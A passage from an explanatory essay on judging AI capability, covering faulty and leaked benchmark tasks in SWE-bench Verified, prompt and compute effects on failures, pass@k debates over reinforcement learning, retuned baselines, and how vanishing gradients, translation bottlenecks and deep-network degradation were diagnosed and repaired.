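| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 42% comes from a review of the whole benchmark, not a sample. It is more than four times what the earlier estimate allowed for, and larger than the share of problems that had seemed out of reach. Some of the errors were probably minor, and some must have been in problems that models were already solving. Part of the 20% may therefore reflect a real limit in the models, but the figure can no longer count as evidence of one.

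SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the sound ones.

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the questions were holding it back. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

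| Fault | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details the description never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functions the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation". That name wasn't in the description, so a correct repair that used another name failed.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, only a few points above the best score at the time. Someone who looked only at the flattening curve could have concluded that programming models were approaching their own limit.

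83.6% is not a true ceiling either, because models can pass faulty tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's chain of thought showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Faulty tests had lowered the scores and leaked answers had raised them, but the size of either effect could not be determined from the total score.

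OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then began looking for the same kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro.

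## Testing the same method again under better conditions

ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two very different scores on the same games because it ran the model with two harnesses. Researchers can make such comparisons on purpose by keeping the method fixed, changing the prompt, the time allowed or the number of attempts, and checking whether the failure goes away. If it does, the method probably already had the ability, unless the new conditions supplied it. If the failure remains, they have shown only that the changes they tried don't fix it.

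Comparisons between methods need a similar check. Researchers often spend months tuning a new design, then compare it with an older one that still uses the settings from the paper that introduced it. Tuning the older design just as thoroughly shows how much of the difference in results comes from the design itself.

### How a capable system can fail

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student who cheats performs well without it, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. Psychologists consider both possibilities in people, but Millière and Rathkopf think language model researchers consider almost only the first. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means missing competence. The cause may instead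 be an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the ability in question, and they distinguish three kinds.

An auxiliary task demand is an extra skill that a test happens to require. In one set of puzzles, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly unless they can run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

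A computational bottleneck limits how much processing a model can do before it answers. Muennighoff and colleagues varied how long a chain of thought one model could write, and its accuracy on difficult mathematics and science problems rose as the limit increased. Tests run only at a low limit would have recorded failures that the same model could avoid with a higher one.

Mechanistic interference occurs when a network has learned a working procedure but another process inside it spoils the result. Memorised answers interfered in this way in Nanda and colleagues' networks for modular addition. Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks for that task can run several procedures at once, so a crude procedure could interfere with a better one. A new prompt may not reveal such interference, and Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the network.

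Unequal conditions also distort comparisons between models and people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

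### When the help supplies the ability

The opposite mistake is to give so much help that the test no longer measures the model's own ability. For example, Zhou and colleagues' prompt for SCAN gave the meaning of every command word, so the model's success shows little about whether it could work out those meanings by itself.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experiment can settle whether the demand lowers performance, but whether it is independent depends on how one defines the ability. In the alphabet dispute, one could argue that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of drawing the analogy, in which case a code tool would be doing some of the reasoning for the model.

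We could also credit the ability to the model and its tools together. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a capacity missing from a bare language model may arise once it has a harness. This is a sensible way to describe a product, but it doesn't show whether the language model would need a new idea to have the ability without tools.

When a model does better with help, the gain is more likely to reflect the model's own ability if the help contains no information about the task. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning improved models even with noisy or spurious rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any gain from them must come from something the model could already do.

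Testers can also withhold help from a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left worked examples out of its prompts so that they could not influence the models' reasoning. Without the examples, models that had not yet had reinforcement learning often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies, but with enough attempts they still produced correct solutions to hard problems.

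### Asking for intermediate steps

The original chain-of-thought experiments are probably the best-known case of a better prompt removing a failure. At the time, making language models larger had improved their arithmetic only slowly. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models eight solved problems before each new one. The ordinary prompt gave only the questions and answers, while the new one added a few sentences of working before each answer. With the new prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 57% of the problems in GSM8K, up from 18%, with no change to its parameters.

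The team then tested why writing out the working helped. Accuracy stayed about the same as without the working when they replaced it with a row of dots, which added tokens without content, or put it after the answer. The model therefore seemed to be using what it wrote, which fits the theory that written steps allow serial computation too long for a single pass. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters gained nothing and often wrote fluent but illogical steps, so the examples alone were not enough to produce the ability.

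A large model could still have learned something from eight worked problems in its prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". A GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic problems in MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

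These experiments pointed towards a later advance, in which developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write such steps without being asked. The experiments didn't show that the remaining failures were also due to the prompt.

### Asking for shorter answers

By 2026, some large models were writing answers that were too long. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found that small models outperformed large ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems under standard prompts. It then tested three small and four large models on those problems with different prompts. One set no length limit, and another asked for fewer than 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading comprehension.

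With short answers, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. The small models' lead shrank by two thirds, from 44.2 to 14.8 points. The large models overtook the small ones on only two of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems on which small models had led | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, short answers |
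|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

The reversals are based on at most 24 problems. The large models were chosen partly because they tended to overelaborate, and the study describes the two-thirds reduction as an upper bound. Two of these models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are also below the study's own threshold of 70 billion for a large model.

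Selecting the problems inflated the original gap and may also have inflated the recovery, because almost any change of wording might have helped the large models on some of them. Testing a reworded prompt without a length limit would show how much of the gain came from brevity. But the problems were also selected because the small models did well on them, so those models' scores should have fallen back towards their usual level. They fell so little that selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

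The study suggests that the models write too much because human raters, whose judgements guide fine-tuning, reward thoroughness. If so, the training objective needs to change, not the architecture. Both model sizes were less accurate when asked for only the answer, which suggests that some written reasoning still helped. PaLM did better when it wrote more, while these models did better when they wrote less, so giving every model the same prompt isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

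### Counting any success in k attempts

A model that usually fails may occasionally succeed. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it for one problem, a tester collects n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the answers, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain only wrong ones. So

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

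With n = 10 answers, c = 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 56 of them include no correct answer. The score for the problem is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives only 0.67. It tends to be too low because it can count the same wrong answer more than once. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

The measure shows what a model can solve given many attempts, but not how useful the model is, because someone with 256 answers and no way to check them doesn't know which to believe.

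The ranking of two models can reverse as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. In this invented example, model A solves each problem with probability 0.05 per attempt. Model B solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 256 | 100% | 80% |

Model B is far better for a user who wants one answer, but model A can eventually solve more.

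### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models, usually called base models, solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened on all the mathematics benchmarks, and tests in programming and visual reasoning gave similar results. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. During one training run, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell.

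Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes solutions a model can already produce more likely, and narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole curve. They suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning do the same.

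They also tested whether the loss would disappear under different conditions. The trained model's answers were less varied, so they raised its temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better, but still worse than the base model.

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and 5 of 6 from AIME.

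In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

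They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the model's attempts contain sound reasoning, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. A sound attempt beats that average by

(1 − p)(α − β),

which is positive, so training makes sound attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts are sound to begin with, so it doesn't show that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

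The two checks are hard to reconcile. The human readers covered only about 30 of the base model's problems, and the automatic judge can make mistakes. Programming should provide better evidence because it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every test. Yue and colleagues' base models still overtook the trained ones on programming, but Wen and colleagues cite a team that found a lasting advantage for its trained model on a newer programming benchmark.

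### ProRL and the question-by-question count

*ProRL* (2025), a reply to Yue and colleagues from researchers at Nvidia, argued that earlier training runs had stopped too soon and had concentrated on mathematics, where base models were already strong. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts.

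Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared its models with their starting model question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Of the 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Luck would produce gains as well as losses, so it doesn't easily explain why losses were 3.6 times as common.

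ProRL's claim held for some tasks. On a one-dimensional form of the ARC puzzles, for example, the first version of the model kept its advantage over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts shown. On a difficult graph-colouring task, however, the trained model was right 96% of the time at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

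Thousands of failures don't prove that success is impossible. After 8,192 failed attempts, one can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. A language model normally assigns every possible text some probability, however tiny, so no answer is strictly impossible even before training. The dispute is therefore about which answers a model can reach in practice.

### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

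Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the limit to how the usual algorithm calculates advantages. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes its advantage as

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of getting at least one success in a group of 8. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Davis and Recht proved that no algorithm in this family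 can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers.

Cai and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a remedy. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem, chose 10 problems that it could barely solve and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the stronger model's solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

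A few dozen solutions made a large difference, which is good evidence that the training signal was at least part of the problem. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find new strategies by itself, because the teacher supplied them. The teacher's help also clearly did more than reveal an existing ability, so the result doesn't count as something the base model could do all along.

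### Better steps and new abilities

Making steps more reliable is harder to distinguish from adding an ability when problems are long. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability 0.3. It solves the whole problem in about 6 of every million attempts, so its pass@256 is only 0.15%. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the problem on 35% of first attempts. This would count as a new ability when measured by pass@256, even though training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

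*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind, that reinforcement learning builds new chains of reasoning from small tasks the model can already solve. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found some evidence for this view in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To reach 38 from 3, 5 and 7, one can calculate 5 × 7 + 3. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using solution structures they had not seen. They had more trouble when the steps formed a long, unbalanced chain than when the calculation split into balanced parts.

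Other tests found less transfer. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that combined two of them. Training did not improve accuracy on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain some of this disagreement. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains, of up to 42% in pass@128, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. Training on problems that pretraining already covered, or that were too far beyond it, brought no such gain. This fits the calculation by Cai and colleagues, since a model needs occasional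 successes to learn from.

More recent results are still mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points on the first attempt, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those values match 20/30 and 19/30, so on a benchmark of 30 problems the drop would be one problem.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. It does show that the base model could solve most of the problems, but by the standard Yue and colleagues used, the rise would be evidence of new ability. Bangera and Gupta's better evidence is that simple classifiers could detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal states about equally well throughout training, so the model did not seem to develop a clearer internal representation of a mistake.

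These studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and helps it solve new ones when it already sometimes succeeds at their parts. Most of the studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading companies can afford. They leave open whether much longer training on better-chosen problems would overcome these limits without new ideas.

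### Giving the old method the same tuning

Researchers can also repeat a comparison between designs after retuning the baseline. In the mid-2010s, researchers proposed several replacements for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network from the 1990s, and reported better results in language modelling. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automatic search to tune the settings of the LSTM and two of the newer designs.

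Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. On a standard collection of newspaper text, the tuned LSTM reached 58.3, compared with a published result of 65.4 for the recurrent highway network. That network also improved when they tuned it, but it stayed behind the LSTM. The LSTM set records on two of the three datasets they used.

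Much of the published difference between the LSTM and the newer designs came from the settings. A reader who trusted the published numbers would have wrongly concluded that the LSTM's design was holding language modelling back and that the new designs had fixed the problem. This finding doesn't mean that the LSTM was the best possible design, and transformers soon replaced it.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks with amounts of computation typical for vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. They used a private Google collection of about four billion labelled images. After fine-tuning, their best network classified 90.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, about the same as published transformers with comparable computing budgets. This result is evidence against the view, held by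 many researchers by the early 2020s, that convolutional networks could not keep up with vision transformers once the training data became large enough.

This result undermines the claim that large-scale image recognition needed the transformer. But some ImageNet labels are ambiguous, so two methods near the top may get the same score even if one is better. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers may have practical advantages, such as using similar components for text and images.

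### Gains that appear only at scale

Equal tuning and equal computation still don't guarantee a fair comparison if the experiment is small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much computation each saved. Together these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. A literature search added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

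They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used, while many other innovations saved about the same proportion of computation at every size.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.05) for an old design and C^(−0.06) for a new one, where C is the training compute. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs

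C^(0.06/0.05) = C^1.2,

so the new design saves a factor of C^0.2. The last column shows an ordinary improvement that saves a factor of 3 at every size.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Saving from the new design | Saving from the ordinary improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 63 | 3 |

A researcher whose largest run is 100 would rank the ordinary improvement first, although the new design matters far more in large runs.

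Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930 by extending their measured curves and adding estimates from the literature. Most of that factor came from the change from LSTMs to transformers. The total depends on extrapolating far beyond their own experiments and on using the LSTM as the starting point. Their finding also limits what a retuned baseline can show. Melis and colleagues compared networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, so they could not have detected an advantage that appears only in much larger ones.

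## Failures traced to a cause and repaired

The inventors of the LSTM, whose scores Melis and colleagues improved by tuning, worked out why earlier recurrent networks could not learn certain tasks and changed the part responsible. Researchers later did much the same for translation networks that failed on long sentences, image networks that got worse with more layers, and networks that gradually stopped learning. All four repairs worked, but in each case other changes also removed at least part of the failure. The diagnoses were therefore better evidence of what was wrong than of which invention the field needed.

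### Recurrent networks and distant inputs

A recurrent network's only record of earlier inputs is its state, a list of numbers that it updates after each input. The state can in principle keep information indefinitely, but the networks of the 1980s and early 1990s learned to use only recent inputs.

Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* describes a simple test. A sequence starts with x or y and ends with the same symbol, which the network has to predict. With a delay of 4 steps between the first and last symbols, a standard learning algorithm succeeded in up to 78% of trials. With a delay of 10 steps, it never succeeded, even after five million training sequences.

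Hochreiter had found the cause in his diploma thesis of 1991. To learn that an early input matters, the algorithm has to pass an error signal back from the end of the sequence, using backpropagation through every step in between. For a unit with a connection of weight w to itself, each step back multiplies the signal by

f′ × w,

where f′ is the slope of the unit's output curve at that step. If every factor is 0.9, only 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of the signal remains after 100 steps. If every factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. A whole network adds up the signals from many such paths, and Hochreiter proved that the total also shrinks exponentially if the weights are small enough.

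The obvious remedies, a larger weight and a higher learning rate, don't help. The logistic curve, a common choice at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so the factor stays below 1 unless the weight is above 4. But a larger weight tends to push the unit towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. If the unit was fully on at the previous step and has no other input, the factor peaks at about 0.22, with a weight of about 1.5. With a weight of 10, it is less than 0.0005. A higher learning rate amplifies the effects of recent and distant inputs equally.

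Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, traced the problem to the way recurrent networks store information. They studied a single unit that had to remember one bit. If its weight is above 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and small disturbances cannot push it from one to the other, so one unit is enough for the task. But the unit resists disturbances because every step shrinks them, and this also shrinks the influence of the early input. With a weight of 1.25, which they used in one experiment, each step near a stable state multiplies a small change by about 0.62, which leaves about 0.00007 of the signal after 20 steps. Training rarely succeeded on long sequences. They concluded that such a system can either store information robustly or learn efficiently from gradients, but not both.

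Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed a memory cell in which the factor is exactly 1. Its content s changes only by addition:

s_t = s_(t−1) + i_t × g_t.

Here g_t is the new information, and i_t, the input gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. Along this path, the derivative of s_t with respect to s_(t−1) is 1, so the product of these derivatives over 1000 steps is still 1. An output gate controls when the content affects the rest of the network.

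Adding new input to the stored value would not have been enough without the gates. In 1993 Sun and colleagues had already proposed a unit that did this, but irrelevant inputs kept disturbing what it stored. In an LSTM, such inputs have almost no effect while the input gate is near 0. The gate also avoids the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, because it keeps disturbances out instead of having to shrink them after they enter, as their unit did.

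Hochreiter gives these results for the test with matching first and last symbols:

| Method | Delay | Weights | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 36 | 22–78% |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 144 | 0% |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 10,404 | 0% |
| Neural sequence chunker | 100 | 10,506 | 33% |
| LSTM | 100 | 10,504 | 100% |

The networks in the last three rows are almost the same size, so extra parameters don't explain the LSTM's success. In a harder version with random symbols in between, the LSTM needed 30,000 training sequences for a delay of 50 steps and only 49,000 for a delay of 1,000.

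Some earlier tests of long memory were too easy to support any diagnosis. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report that randomly guessing weights until the network worked solved many of these tests faster than the proposed algorithms did. Guessing is impractical when a task needs many weights or very precise ones.

Researchers also tried repairs other than the memory cell. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, gave parts of the state slower time scales so that the signal could travel back in fewer steps. This clearly reduced errors on sequences of up to 100 steps. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, scaled down any gradient that exceeded a set size, which prevents explosions, and added a penalty to discourage vanishing. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*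 (2015) mentions that Martens and Sutskever succeeded in 2011 with an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss.

Careful initialisation is the simplest alternative. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, used units whose output equals their input when it is positive and is 0 otherwise. Each unit started with a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. An active unit therefore has a slope of 1 and a factor of 1 at the start of training, though training can change the factor. They reported results comparable to an LSTM's on four benchmarks, including language modelling and speech recognition. Gates were therefore not necessary for learning long dependencies, at least on those tasks. But Hochreiter's analysis was right that a repair must keep the product of the factors from vanishing or exploding.

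### Translation and the fixed-length vector

In 2014 several groups were building translation systems from two recurrent networks. The encoder turned the source sentence into a single vector, and the decoder wrote the translation from that vector. The encoder in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) had 1,000 units, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into a vector of the same size as a five-word sentence.

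The measure of quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many of the words and short phrases in a translation also appear in a human translation. Moses is an older system that translates phrase by phrase.

| System | Sentences of 10–20 words | All sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 20.99 | 13.92 |
| Moses | 32.00 | 33.30 |

Moses scored slightly higher on the full set, which included the long sentences, so length does not lower every system's score. The neural system made some drastic errors on long sentences, such as turning a sentence about keeping cannabis businesses away from schools into one about children's rights and a blood collection company.

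Cho and colleagues first trained the system only on sentences of up to 30 words. They saw a similar trend after training on sentences of up to 50 words, which suggests that the 30-word limit did not cause the drop. They mainly hypothesized that the vector lacked the capacity to represent a long sentence. They also suspected the decoder, because a second, very different encoder had the same problem. But that encoder also produced a single vector of fixed length, so the result fits both explanations.

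Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the bottleneck with the mechanism now called attention:

1. The encoder keeps a separate vector h_j for each source word, describing the word and its surroundings.
2. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network compares the decoder's state s_(i−1) with every h_j and gives each a score, e_ij.
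3. The system converts the scores into weights that add up to 1: α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik).
4. The decoder receives the weighted sum c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j and uses it to choose the word.

With three source words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so c_i is mostly the first word's vector. The next word of the translation gets new scores and a new c_i. Nobody has to label which words correspond, because training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model.

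The new system contains the old one as a special case. If c_i always equals the final state of the encoder's forward pass, the result is the earlier design. Bahdanau and colleagues trained both systems twice, with different limits on sentence length, and got these BLEU scores on all test sentences:

| Longest sentence in training | Single vector | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
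| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention system trained on shorter sentences beat the single-vector system trained on longer ones, so a lack of long training examples was not the main problem. The single-vector systems' scores fell sharply on longer sentences, while the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. That system also made fewer than half as many parameter updates as its single-vector counterpart, in about the same time, so extra training doesn't explain its lead.

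However, the attention system also read the source sentence in both directions, which the old one did not. It outperformed the old system on sentences of every length, with the largest gains on long ones. Some of the overall gain may therefore have come from reading in both directions or from other benefits of attention, rather than from removing the bottleneck.

Later tests were less favourable on very long sentences. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that a neural system with attention was generally better than a phrase-based one, but fell behind on sentences of 60 or more tokens. With 80 or more, its translations were much too short. *Modeling Source Syntax for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports a similar weakness above 50 words. It attributes this to the tendency to stop early and to the training data, which contained no sentences above that length.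 If that is right, attention had repaired one cause of the failure, and repairing the others required no new architecture.

Other repairs kept the single vector. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) improved results by splitting long sentences into clauses and translating them separately. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used deeper networks. Its single-vector system did much better than a shallower one at nearly all lengths, but still did worse than its attention system on long sentences. Attention was therefore the most effective of these repairs for long sentences.

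Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that attention also adds computation, because the system scores every pair of source and target words. Translating a 40-word sentence into 40 words takes 1,600 scores, and translating a 4,000-word document into 4,000 words would take 16 million. They thought this was acceptable for sentences but might limit the method's use in other tasks. Transformers, which dropped the recurrent networks and kept attention, have the same problem with long texts.

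### Image networks that got worse with depth

By 2015 the best image classifiers had between 16 and 30 layers. Deeper networks had generally been more accurate, but beyond a certain depth, adding layers made results worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained convolutional networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more mistakes on the test pictures than the 20-layer network.

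The 56-layer network also had a higher error on the training pictures, so overfitting, the usual explanation when a larger network does worse, cannot be the cause. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so its error is low on those examples and high on new ones.

The 56-layer network didn't lack expressive power either. If we copy a trained 20-layer network and add 36 layers that pass on their input unchanged, we get a 56-layer network with exactly the same training error. Suitable parameters for the deeper network therefore exist, but the training algorithm didn't find them or any as good.

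He and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, where they checked two further explanations. Training for three times as long didn't remove it. Vanishing gradients seemed an unlikely cause because the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, and the gradients stayed a healthy size. They traced the failure to difficulty in optimisation and suspected that deep networks of this kind learn exponentially slowly, but left the reason to future work.

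Their repair makes it easy for layers to pass on their input. A block of two or three layers normally has to compute its whole output. In a residual network, a shortcut adds the block's input x to what the layers compute:

y = F(x) + x.

If the best output is x itself, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. If it is 1.02x, F has to learn only 0.02x. The shortcut needs no parameters, so He and colleagues could compare networks with the same depth, width, number of parameters and almost the same computation. They report these error rates on ImageNet:

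| Layers | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts barely changed the error with 18 layers, where training already worked well, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points with 34 layers. On CIFAR-10, residual networks reached test errors of 8.75% with 20 layers, 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. The error of a 110-layer network without shortcuts stayed above 60%.

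He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. Its training error fell below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, higher than with 110 layers. This time, overfitting is a reasonable explanation.

Layers in residual networks generally produced smaller outputs than layers in ordinary ones, which gives some support to the idea behind the repair, that the best correction to x is usually small. But the repair may be incomplete. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) trained simplified versions of both designs and found that going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without shortcuts and 1.5 with them.

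The formula is similar to the one for the LSTM's memory cell, with layers in place of time steps. Both add a correction to a value that otherwise passes through unchanged. The highway network, a related design from the same year, even put gates on its shortcuts.

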